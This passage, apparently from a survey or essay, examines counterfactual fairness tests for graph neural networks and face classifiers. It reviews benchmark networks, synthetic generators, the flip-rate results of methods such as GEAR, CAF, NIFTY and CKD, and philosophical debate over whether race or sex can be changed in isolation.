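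### What a link means in German, Bail and Credit

Most of this work uses networks that link people because their records are similar, not because they know each other. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built three of these networks, called Bail, Credit and German, from ordinary tables. German, the smallest, links 1,000 bank clients based on how similar their credit accounts are. Credit uses spending and payment patterns, and Bail uses criminal records and demographics. Two linked defendants may never have met, and one may have left custody in 1990 and the other in 2009.

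The number of links depends on how similar two records must be to be linked. The Credit dataset has at least two versions, with the same 30,000 people. Ma and colleagues used one with 137,377 links, about nine per person, while other researchers have used one with 1,421,858, about 95 per person. Results on Credit may therefore come from very different networks.

When links come from a similarity rule, a fitted link model is also unnecessary. After changing the features, a researcher could rerun the original rule on the new records to get the new links, which should change few ties between people whose records stay the same. The resulting network would show whose records are similar in the counterfactual world, but not who would know whom.

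*Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022), a literature review, lists these conversions among the sources of a fast-growing supply of test data. In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024), Qian, Mao and colleagues tested whether the links add anything by comparing a basic graph neural network with an ordinary neural network that uses only each person's own features. The ordinary network was more accurate on Bail and Credit, and about as accurate on German. Its gap in demographic parity was also much smaller on all three. Qian and colleagues explain that the links repeat information the features already contain, and may add noise.

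### Replacement networks

Qian and colleagues then repaired the three networks by adding and deleting links. In German, for example, they deleted 4,000 links between people in one group who had different labels. They added 2,500 between randomly chosen people who shared both group and label. For Credit, they report 30,000 deletions in the text, but their link counts imply 300,000.

| Network | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with links | Parity gap without links | Parity gap with links |
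|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 points | 11.5 points |
| New German | 71.4% | 82.1% | 7.3 points | 24.5 points |
| New Bail | 88.1% | 92.2% | 0.8 points | 10.0 points |
| New Credit | 76.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 points | 16.9 points |

In the new versions, a model gains accuracy by using the links. However, Qian and colleagues added and deleted links according to the labels the model has to predict. The gain shows that they put useful information into the links, and it isn't evidence of how real relationships carry information. The new networks are better for comparing methods that have to use links without picking up their bias, but they don't represent a society any more accurately.

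The same benchmark has two fully synthetic networks of 5,000 people each. The program draws each person's attribute and label, then links each pair with a probability that depends on both people's attributes and labels. In one network, the chance of a link is 0.8% for two people who both have attribute 0 and label 0, and at most 0.2% for any pair with different labels. A researcher could store these draws and compute exact counterfactuals after deciding whether the label changes with the attribute. Qian and colleagues don't do this and measure only group fairness.

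In *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, a plan for a doctoral project, Nasiri (2025) repeats their critique and proposes to use their generator. The planned test cases would change only the sensitive attribute and preserve each person's number of neighbours. The new data would therefore still rest on the assumption that the attribute does not affect friendships.

Other replacements use real relationships. Qian and colleagues collected two networks from Twitter. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) describes Credit and Bail as "essentially tabular data". Sasaki extracted three more networks from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and things.

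| Network | People | Meaning of a link | Sensitive attribute | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 3,508 | one athlete follows another on Twitter | race | basketball or baseball |
| Occupation | 6,951 | one user follows another on Twitter | gender | psychology or computer science |
| YAGO | 127,752 | a relationship such as parent or sibling | nationality, Western or not | politics and education, or the arts |
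| DBpedia | 152,035 | as in YAGO | as in YAGO | as in YAGO |
| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | as in YAGO | gender | politician or not |

None of the five has counterfactuals, which makes results on Sport hard to interpret. A graph neural network identified the athletes' sport with 95% accuracy but had a demographic parity gap of 81 points. In the data, 92% of the white athletes and 7% of the Black athletes play baseball, so a perfect predictor would have a gap of about 86 points. The gap therefore cannot show whether the model uses an athlete's race or recognises the sport from whom the athlete follows. A counterfactual test could distinguish the two, but someone would first have to decide whom a baseball player of another race would follow.

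The knowledge graphs are large, but much of their data is of little use for testing. Only 3,257 people in DBpedia have both a recorded nationality group and a label. The networks are also sparse. Sasaki lists 349,942 links for YAGO, but the totals listed for older networks count every link twice and include a link from each person to themselves. If the YAGO total was counted the same way, the network has about 111,000 distinct links between people, or fewer than two relatives per person.

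Holding links fixed when someone's gender changes is more reasonable for family ties than for friendships, because a daughter would still have the same parents if she were a son. Nationality is harder, since relatives usually share it and changing it for one person alone would create an unusual family. Gender can also affect whose career gets them an entry in Wikidata, so some people might not be in the network at all if their gender were different.

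## How graph models score and how the generator affects the ranking

To measure a flip rate on a network, a tester must decide whose attributes to change and what else changes with them. Research teams have chosen differently, and most have tested their fairness methods on networks they designed themselves. A method that almost never changes its predictions on one team's network may do no better than an ordinary model on another's.

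### Whose attributes to change

A graph neural network uses the features of a person's neighbours, so a loan applicant's score can depend on the race of the applicant's friends. Ma and colleagues therefore define graph counterfactual fairness for the whole network at once. A model satisfies it if, for every person i,

P((Z<sub>i</sub>)<sub>S←s′</sub> | X, A) = P((Z<sub>i</sub>)<sub>S←s″</sub> | X, A)

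for any two assignments s′ and s″. An assignment is a list that puts every person in group 0 or group 1. X and A are the observed features and links, and Z<sub>i</sub> is the model's learned description of person i, from which it makes its prediction. The flip rate between two assignments is

(number of people for whom ŷ<sub>i</sub>(s′) ≠ ŷ<sub>i</sub>(s″)) / n

where ŷ<sub>i</sub>(s) is the prediction for person i after the program recomputes the network under assignment s.

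There are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to assign n people to two groups, so testers try only a few. Ma and colleagues put nobody, a random half or everybody in group 1. Guo and colleagues compare the actual assignment with one in which everyone switches groups.

These choices detect different kinds of unfairness. Suppose a woman in group 1 has four friends, two from each group. The table shows three quantities a model might rely on, with her friendships held fixed for simplicity.

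| Model relies on | Actual | Only she changes | Everyone changes | All in group 0 | All in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of her friends in group 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Her group minus that share | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If a person has two friends in each group and a model relies on her friends' groups, changing only her own group will not expose this. Switching everyone's group will not either, because she will still have two friends in each. Comparing "all in group 0" with "all in group 1" will expose it, but will miss a model that relies on how she differs from her friends. The random half can detect that kind of model.

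### Changing only the attribute entry

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* uses a simpler test, which flips one person's attribute "while keeping everything else constant". The paper also introduces a training method called NIFTY, which makes altered copies of the network by flipping attributes, adding noise to other features and deleting random links. It then penalises the model if a person's description differs between the original and a copy.

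Changing the attribute's entry and nothing else gives the right counterfactual only if the attribute affects nobody's other features or links. That assumption is false in GEAR's network, and Ma and colleagues think it is usually false in real life too, since race can influence where people live and whom they know.

A model that never receives the attribute column automatically passes the flip-only test, because flipping that column does not change the model's input. On GEAR's network, such a model could still infer almost everyone's attribute from the other features. The test therefore detects little beyond direct use of the column.

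NIFTY's fairness results depend heavily on the test. Its developers report that it improved fairness by an average of 92% across five graph neural networks, using their own definition of fairness and the German, Bail and Credit networks. When Ma and colleagues added NIFTY to a standard graph neural network and tested it on GEAR's synthetic network, the flip rate rose from 10.1% to 20.8%.

### Scores on GEAR's network

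In 2022, Ma and colleagues compared GEAR with seven other models. GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN are standard graph neural networks with no fairness training. C-ENC and FairGNN train a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the model's descriptions, and penalise the model when the guesses are correct. In the table, accuracy and the demographic parity gap are for the synthetic network, and all figures are averages of ten runs.

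| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Flip rate, synthetic | Flip rate, Bail | Flip rate, Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.6% | 6.0 points | 10.1% | 13.2% | 4.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 71.2% | 5.3 points | 17.2% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| GIN | 68.2% | 8.1 points | 30.1% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| C-ENC | 66.5% | 4.8 points | 63.3% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| FairGNN | 66.8% | 4.2 points | 67.8% | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| NIFTY with GCN | 61.8% | 19.9 points | 20.8% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
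| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 66.4% | 4.8 points | 14.7% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| GEAR | 71.8% | 6.4 points | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

On the synthetic network, FairGNN has the smallest parity gap and the highest flip rate. The parity gaps vary a lot from run to run, so its lead on parity could be due to chance, but the difference in flip rates is far too large to be explained that way.

The structure of the network may explain the contrast. Based on the published link counts, about 46% of the friends of people in group 1 are in group 1, compared with 35% of the friends of people in group 0. A model that relies heavily on friends' groups will therefore treat the two groups fairly similarly, and its parity gap can stay small. The counterfactual test moves the share of friends in group 1 from 0% to 100%, which can change the same model's prediction for most people. Such uniform networks are also unlike anything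 in the model's training data.

FairGNN's 67.8% cannot be the average disagreement over all pairs of network versions, which is the most obvious way to calculate the score. Each prediction is yes or no, so with three versions of the network, at most two of the three pairs can disagree, and the average cannot exceed 66.7%. Ma and colleagues must have averaged differently, perhaps by comparing each version with the original network.

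Counterfactuals account for only a small part of GEAR's improvement over GraphSAGE. When Ma and colleagues removed them all from GEAR's training, its flip rate on the synthetic network was still only 1.2%, compared with 17.2% for GraphSAGE. Training with simple attribute flips reduced the rate to 0.6%, and the full method reduced it to 0.2%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from another part of the design, possibly GEAR's use of a selected group of 20 people for each prediction.

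GEAR ranks first on all three networks, but the order of the other models changes. FairGNN's flip rate is almost seven times as high as GCN's on the synthetic network, a third as high on Bail and two and a half times as high on Credit.

### Scores on CAF's network

A year later, Guo and colleagues tested their method, CAF, on their own synthetic network. CAF had a flip rate of 7.12%, compared with 11.76% for GraphSAGE. NIFTY and GEAR did not consistently beat the models without fairness training, even though GEAR had almost eliminated flips on the network its own developers built.

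CAF's flip rate of 7.12% and GEAR's of 0.2% are not comparable, because the two tests change different people's attributes and have different ideal scores. A perfect predictor would score zero on CAF's network but could reach about 3% on GEAR's, where neighbours' attributes slightly affect the label.

The matched people that CAF uses as counterfactuals seem to help. Without the part of the training objective that uses them, CAF's flip rate was 10.42%, so this part accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points by which CAF beats GraphSAGE. CAF also depends on a preliminary round of training, which supplies guesses for missing labels. When Guo and colleagues skipped that round, the flip rate rose to 13.47%, worse than GraphSAGE's.

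### Why a method may lead on its own team's network

Each team's test relies on much the same assumptions as its training method. The table includes MPVA, a method by Dai and colleagues that estimates the attribute's effect and penalises it during training.

| Method | Counterfactuals used in training | The team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | attribute entry flipped, other features fixed | the same flip |
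| GEAR | features and links decoded again after a person's or neighbours' attributes change | a network in which the attribute affects features, links and labels |
| CAF | similar people from the other group with the same label | a network in which the attribute never affects the label |
| MPVA | features recomputed with everyone in one group, links fixed | networks with fixed links |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge the connection between CAF's success and their generator when they attribute that success to good representations "in our assumed biased generation process". CAF and the generator both separate content from environment. CAF's rule that matches must have the same label is always correct on their network but would sometimes be wrong on GEAR's.

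Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that matching the generator helps. In one experiment, their generator let people's attributes influence others up to three links away. Their model estimated the effect more accurately with three layers, which gave it the same reach, than with fewer or more. On real data, nobody would know how many layers to choose.

Rankings can also change when the generator's equations stay the same. Dai and colleagues made their two semi-synthetic credit datasets with one program and different settings. The table gives the true change in each model's rate of positive predictions when everyone moves from one group to the other.

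| Training | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 19.6 points | 68.8 points |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 42.2 points | 18.7 points |
| Penalty on causal effects, ignoring links | 19.0 points | 69.8 points |
| MPVA | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |

Penalising the parity gap more than doubled the true effect in the first dataset and cut it by almost three quarters in the second. Testing on only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

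Besides shared assumptions, a team's method may win because the researchers tuned it more carefully than its rivals, or because it is a newer, better method. GEAR's low flip rate without any counterfactuals suggests that its decoder's resemblance to the generator was not the main cause. The results are good evidence that rankings do not carry over from one network to another, but weaker evidence about why.

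### Results from other causal models and real records

Ma and colleagues report generally consistent results across several causal models, but they fitted those models to Bail and Credit, so the results do not cover the ranking on the synthetic network. The one fitted model they published also has the same kind of link formula as the synthetic generator, so a method suited to one is likely to suit the other.

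On real records, Guo and colleagues measure only predictive performance and group fairness, so they don't need fitted counterfactuals. Across 12 results on the German, Bail and Credit datasets, CAF's average rank was 1.75, compared with 3.83 for NIFTY and 4.08 for GEAR. These ranks support CAF as a practical method, but FairGNN's scores show that a model can have a small parity gap and still have a very high flip rate.

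The comparison on Credit may not use the same network for every model. Guo and colleagues' figures for GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN, FairGNN and GEAR on Bail and Credit match those in Ma and colleagues' earlier table, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from there. But Guo and colleagues list about ten times as many links for Credit as Ma and colleagues do. If they trained CAF on the larger network, the different links could explain part of its advantage.

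These three networks also cover a narrow range of social patterns. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) points out that linking people with similar records produces strongly homophilous networks. A method that does well on all three may therefore fail for people whose neighbours mostly differ from them.

Dai and colleagues calculated counterfactual scores on real records, and their results conflict with Ma and colleagues'. On Credit, Ma and colleagues found that NIFTY cut GCN's flip rate from 4.2% to 0.4%. In Dai and colleagues' test, the attribute changed the rate of positive predictions by 9.8 points for NIFTY and 7.1 for GCN. The two teams used different fitted models, scores and sensitive attributes (age in one case, sex in the other), so the reversal could have several causes.

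The differences are more extreme on German, where the effect was 99.9 points for NIFTY, 36.7 for GEAR and 0.3 for MPVA. NIFTY's score means that it would classify almost everyone one way if they were all men and the other way if they were all women. But Dai and colleagues calculated these effects with MPVA's fitted model, which also supplied the penalty in MPVA's training, so MPVA was almost certain to score best. GEAR's result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.7 points over five runs.

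The German task appears to differ between papers. Dai and colleagues' ordinary GCN classified 97.6% of the clients correctly, whereas Guo and colleagues reported an F1 score (a related measure of accuracy) of only 80% for GCN. A gap that large suggests the two teams prepared the data differently.

### What newer papers measure

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used GEAR's equations to test programs that detect anomalous people in a network. They created the anomalies by adding dense groups of friends, which made up 5% of the people, and then added fairness training to three existing detectors. They scored each detector by the difference between the share of people it flagged when the attribute was set to 0 and the share it flagged when the attribute was set to 1.

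| Detector | Original | With fairness training |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 7.32 points | 6.71 points |
| DONE | 4.09 points | 3.41 points |
| GADNR | 4.69 points | 0.57 points |

All three scores improved, but it is unclear whether the improvements are reliable. Wang and colleagues describe the error figures in their table as standard errors. If so, none of the improvements is larger than about 1.6 standard errors, and chance could explain each of them. If the figures are instead standard deviations over the ten runs, all three improvements are clear. The score also measures net change, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. The new training flips only the attribute column, although the attribute also changes other features in GEAR's equations.

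Several other methods use counterfactuals in training but report only group fairness scores, which don't measure whether an individual's prediction would change. Wo and colleagues reduced GCN's parity gap on a Pokec network from 3.75 points to 0.67. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, search for similar real people, as CAF does, but use learned stand-ins for an attribute missing from the training data. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) presents a diffusion model that generates fairer networks and reports parity and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) for classifiers trained on them.

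*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a fairness audit for tabular data that does not rely on one set of causal assumptions. The method resamples the data many times, infers a causal graph from each sample, repeats the audit under each graph, and reports the average score with a confidence interval. In a test on 1,000 simulated records, the scores changed with the assumptions that the researchers imposed. The causal graph was most uncertain when they ruled out any effect of the sensitive attribute on one of the features. For a social network, a similar audit would also need to account for different theories of how friendships form.

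### A test on independent generators

The best way to settle the ranking would be to run every method on generators designed by people who had not developed any of the methods. *Synthetic Graph Generation to Benchmark Graph Learning* (2022) argues more generally that researchers have too few datasets per task to learn much about how graph methods perform. Generators can supply as many networks as researchers need, and storing the noise used to generate each network makes its counterfactuals exact.

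The generators should differ in what the attribute affects:

1. nothing else, so that NIFTY's flip is exact;
2. a person's own features;
3. features and friendships;
4. features, friendships and the neighbours' labels.

Some generated networks should include clustering and people with very many connections. The method in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* could help, since it generates semi-synthetic networks with a chosen pattern of homophily.

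Each method should get the same amount of tuning, on different networks from those used for the final scores. Testers should use the same set of assignments throughout, including uniform, random and reversed ones. They should report accuracy beside the flip rate, because a model that predicts the same label for everyone has a flip rate of zero. They should also report the flip rate of a perfect predictor, which will be above zero wherever the attribute affects the label.

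If GEAR or CAF did best on all four kinds of generator, the claims made for it would be much stronger. If each did best only where the generator shared its assumptions, a user would have to choose between them by deciding which assumptions suited the real network. Guo and colleagues have already run GEAR on CAF's network, so a quick first step would be to run CAF on GEAR's and score both methods in both ways. Large networks could be slow, since GEAR did not finish within an hour on Credit's 30,000 people when Dai and colleagues timed it, but the synthetic networks have only 2,000 people.

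## Which features should change with the attribute

Anyone who writes a network generator has to decide what the sensitive attribute affects. Editing a photograph requires the same decision, even with a perfect editor, because the instruction "change only the person's sex" doesn't specify whether make-up or hairstyle should change too.

The choice can determine whether a model passes the test. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60. A Black applicant gets 50 points for her finances and 5 for her neighbourhood, so the lender turns her down. If a white version of her would live in the same neighbourhood, she also scores 55 and the model looks fair. If the white version would live in a neighbourhood that scores 12 points, she gets 62 and the loan, so the model looks unfair.

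### Caused, correlated and constitutive features

A feature can be related to a sensitive attribute in several ways:

- Caused: the attribute brings the feature about, as male hormones make beards grow. The feature should change in the counterfactual.
- Merely correlated: the feature goes with the attribute in the data, but the attribute doesn't produce it. If a photographer happened to take most of the men outdoors, the background would correlate with sex. The feature should stay the same.
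- Constitutive: the feature is part of what belonging to the category means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give the example of August and summer. August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because August is by definition a summer month there. Changing the category while keeping such a feature may make no sense.

A beard is the easiest case, but the right edit is clear in only one direction. An editor that makes a man look like a woman should remove his beard, but nothing in the original photograph determines whether an editor that makes a woman look like a man should add one.

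It is harder to decide whether make-up should change with gender. Anatomy doesn't cause women to wear make-up, but growing up as a woman where people expect it often does, and that expectation may be part of what being a woman means there. Jung and colleagues left the question open in CelebA-CF by tolerating changes in make-up.

They treat hair length as merely correlated with sex, arguing that features such as a beard or hairline don't cause long hair. That is true, but if "sex" means living as a man or a woman, then sex does influence how people wear their hair.

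In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has classified as high-risk, and ask what the world would look like if he were white. He might have white parents, or white grandparents as well. His family might live in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a majority-white one. They leave the question open and note that the fairness literature has no established answer.

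Whether friendships should change with the attribute depends partly on whether neighbourhoods should. Guo and colleagues describe two friends who live in the same neighbourhood, and ask whether they would still be friends if they lived in different ones. If race affects where people live, and living nearby leads to friendship, then changing someone's race should change some of their friends. A test that flips only the attribute keeps their friends the same.

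Most of these disagreements come down to what the attribute refers to:

| Feature | If the attribute is how a face looks | If it is a life lived as a member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Beard | change | change |
| Make-up | keep | often change |
| Hair length | keep | often change |
| Neighbourhood | keep | may change |
| Friends | keep | may change |

### Fewer flips without a smaller group gap

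The blond-hair classifier that Jung and colleagues trained on edited pairs had a much lower flip rate on CelebA than the ordinary one (2.53% against 10.26%) but a larger equalized-odds gap (51.01 points against 47.10). Holding hair length fixed may help explain this combination. The 3.9-point increase in the gap could be chance, however, because each gap is an average of four training runs, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 1.7 points. The gap on LFW also rose slightly, from 7.7 to 8.7 points, with similar uncertainty. It is safer to conclude that removing three quarters of the flips on CelebA did not shrink the group gap.

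Jung and colleagues prove a theorem about how this can happen. Let v be the part of a picture that shows the label, such as the hair colour. Let g and g′ be two versions of the part that shows a correlated feature, such as short and long hair. If a classifier is counterfactually fair and the attribute doesn't cause the correlated feature, then

|P(Ŷ = y′ | S = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | S = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ<sub>v</sub> P(v | Y = y) × max<sub>g,g′</sub> |P(Ŷ = y′ | v, g) − P(Ŷ = y′ | v, g′)|

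The left side is the gap between the sexes among people with the same true label. The right side is the most that changing hair length can alter the prediction, averaged over those people's hair colours.

Suppose a classifier ignores the face but correctly labels 90% of blond people when their hair is long and 50% when it is short. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it correctly labels 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% of the women and 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54% of the men. The gap is 28 points, within the theorem's limit of 40. The flip rate is still zero because the edit doesn't change hair length.

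The theorem gives only an upper limit. If men and women had equally long hair, the gap in this example would disappear, however much the classifier relied on length. The proof also depends on blond hair looking the same on men and women. If blond men in CelebA have darker hair than blond women, a classifier could miss more of the men without using hair length.

To measure reliance on hair length, Jung and colleagues edited 160 CelebA faces, 40 for each combination of sex and blond or non-blond hair. They drew strokes where hair should grow or disappear, and a diffusion model filled in the details. Changing the hair length flipped 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4% of those from the classifier trained on pairs. Jung and colleagues suggest that a classifier that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on others. The higher rate fits this explanation, but the difference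 is only about eight faces.

Hair length probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The 51-point gap must be among blond people, because most people in CelebA aren't blond and the classifier labels 94% of all faces correctly. The hair edits flipped about 33 predictions. Even if all 33 were among the 80 blond people, their flip rate would be 41%, so the gap could be at most about 41 points under the theorem. Other correlates must contribute, or the theorem's assumptions don't quite hold. Jung and colleagues also name fringes and hats as likely candidates.

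In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues sorted pictures of animals and vehicles into two classes and used two kinds of distortion to stand in for sex and hair length. Because they added the distortions themselves, they could make exact counterfactuals without an image editor. Training on pairs kept the flip rate low throughout, but the group gap grew as the two distortions became more closely correlated. At one fairly strong correlation, training on pairs gave a flip rate of 2.1% and a gap of 33.2 points, compared with 17.9% and 27.5 points for ordinary training.

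### When counterfactual fairness does imply group fairness

Anthis and Veitch had already worked out when the two kinds of fairness coincide. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only features that the attribute doesn't cause. If those features are also statistically unrelated to the attribute, the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Other group measures apply when the way the data were collected creates a relationship:

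- Measurement error: the police record crimes by one group more often, although both groups commit them equally. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- Selection on the label: both having a disease and being wealthy make people more likely to have a laboratory test, and the data include only people with tests. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds.
- Selection on the predictors: a bank has data only on its own customers, and both their finances and their group affected whether they joined. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, which means that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in both groups.

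They checked this by adding an invented attribute to real income records and creating each kind of bias in turn. Their counterfactually fair predictor averages two predictions for each person, one for each value of the attribute. The table gives the difference between the groups on each measure, in percentage points.

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
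| Measurement error | −0.1 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the measure that the theory picks out is close to zero. An auditor who knew how the bias arose could therefore test counterfactual fairness using ordinary records, without counterfactuals.

The equivalence rests on three assumptions. First, nothing causes both the attribute and the other variables. Second, the attribute and the outcome are linked only through biases such as these, so neither affects the other. Third, no causal effects cancel exactly. The third assumption fails in the earlier example, where the attribute raises half of people's test scores and lowers the rest.

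Jung and colleagues argue that photographs violate the first assumption. In a table of records, sex is usually not caused by any other variable. In a photograph, sex is a collection of visible features, which can share causes with hair length or accessories. A classifier can then use none of the features the editor changes and still treat men and women differently.

This conclusion depends on the narrow meaning of sex. If sex means living as a man or a woman, hair length is partly an effect of it, and a classifier that relies on hair length is not counterfactually fair. The experiment then shows that face edits miss one way sex affects predictions.

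### Reducing reliance on correlated features

Jung and colleagues propose a remedy based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the teacher.
2. For each pair of training faces x and x′, average the teacher's internal descriptions of the two: t = ½[f<sub>T</sub>(x) + f<sub>T</sub>(x′)].
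3. Train a second classifier, the student, to predict the correct labels while keeping ‖f(x) − t‖² + ‖f(x′) − t‖² small.

Because both faces have the same target, the student learns to ignore what the editor changed. The target comes from an ordinary classifier, which relied less on hair length than the classifier trained on pairs, so the student should too. The table compares CKD with other methods, including MFD, which uses no edited faces and trains a classifier to represent men and women similarly.

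| Training | Accuracy, CelebA | Flip rate, CelebA | Group gap, CelebA | Flip rate, LFW | Group gap, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Similar outputs for pairs | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| MFD | 94.4% | 4.6% | 19.0 points | 16.1% | 2.2 points |
| MFD with edited faces | 93.8% | 3.9% | 14.4 points | 19.4% | 2.5 points |
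| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

CKD reduced both kinds of unfairness on both datasets. On CelebA, changing hair length flipped 10.9% of its predictions, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary classifier. When the teacher was a classifier trained on pairs, the student's gap was 34.5 points instead of 13.2, which supports the idea that the student inherits its teacher's reliance on correlated features.

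The improvement came with a rise in the share of CelebA faces that the classifier got wrong, from 4.5% to 6.9%. CKD has a clear advantage only on LFW, since MFD with edited faces did about as well on CelebA. On the edited faces in CelebA-CF, CKD's gap was larger than the ordinary classifier's (21.9 points against 15.9). That comparison uses only 230 faces, few of them blond men, and CKD was much more accurate across the whole set (90% against 77%).

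### Whether race or sex can change alone

These tests all assume that someone could have had a different race or sex and otherwise been the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat white men. She accepts that experiments like this are possible but denies that they isolate the effect of race.

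Her argument, together with the one she later made with Lily Hu, has these steps:

1. A counterfactual test compares two versions of a person who differ only in the attribute.
2. Race and sex are social categories. History and institutions, such as slavery, segregation and expectations about work, give them their meaning.
3. Some of the features that researchers treat as effects of a category are therefore part of it.
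4. Changing those features while holding the category fixed, or the reverse, changes what the category means.
5. A test that changes race alone must therefore reduce it to outward signs, such as skin colour or a name.
6. Decisions based on those signs are discriminatory because of what the signs mean in society, so the test leaves out what makes discrimination wrong.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the third and fourth steps with religion. A causal diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the Pope's infallibility and to attendance at Sunday Mass. The usual rules would let a researcher replace Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged, but Catholicism would then no longer be the same religion.

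Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the difference vanished within departments because women applied more often to competitive ones. Judea Pearl treats choice of department as an effect of sex and holds it fixed to find the direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in universities. Without that association, sex would mean something else, and its effect on admissions might differ.

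The last step of the argument uses a hypothetical admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is unreasonable, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that sex discrimination is, because nobody else treats earlobes as important. A counterfactual test would find the same form of effect in both cases.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart reach a similar conclusion by elimination in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. If race were a biological trait, a researcher could imagine changing it alone, but they consider that view scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they argue, a researcher can't separate it from the injustices that created it.

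When the test concerns a single photograph, the weakest part of the objection is its step from categories to individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a tester can describe a Catholic who never attends Mass to a decision-maker and record the response. Editing one face likewise changes neither society's ideas about sex nor the model that learned from them. The resulting flip rate describes how that model behaves, regardless of which account of race or sex is correct.

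The objection is much stronger against network tests that assign everyone to the same group. A society with only one racial group would not have racial groups as we now understand them, so equations that describe who befriends whom in a divided society may not apply.

The earlobe example also suggests that in any test of this kind, a flip rate can show that a model responds to something, but we need a reason from outside the test to care about that response.

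Other philosophers defend the idea that race is a cause. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that nobody can explain racial discrimination without treating race as one. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* identifies two proposals for keeping counterfactual methods. One is to treat race as a cluster of components and change them separately, as Wasow and Sen (2025) also do in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. For example, a face editor could change skin colour, and a network generator could change the neighbourhood. The other is to study how people perceive race.

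### Testing perceived race and sex

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying the effect of a decision-maker's perception of a trait instead of the effect of the trait itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes it to be. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications, such as Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's in 2004, do this.

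This approach also helps decide which features should stay fixed. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. On this view, anything determined earlier, including where the applicant lives and went to school, stays the same. For edited faces, this supports changing only the features from which viewers infer sex or race.

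But a test that holds the past fixed can't measure how race shaped it. The lender in the opening example would pass, because the applicant already lived in her neighbourhood before anyone read her application. If segregation is the reason she lives there, the test will miss its effect on her score.

The approach also leaves open what a perception of race includes. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which names common among Black Americans also led people to form beliefs about class and criminal record. A researcher who adjusts for those beliefs may be removing part of the effect of perceived race, but one who doesn't is measuring more than a reaction to skin colour or ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the choice requires a theory of fair treatment, which researchers often apply without stating it.

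They also describe evidence that people don't perceive race separately from everything else. In one study, people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if they wore high-status clothes. The same edited face might therefore look white above a business suit and ambiguous above overalls, even though the editor kept the clothing fixed as instructed.

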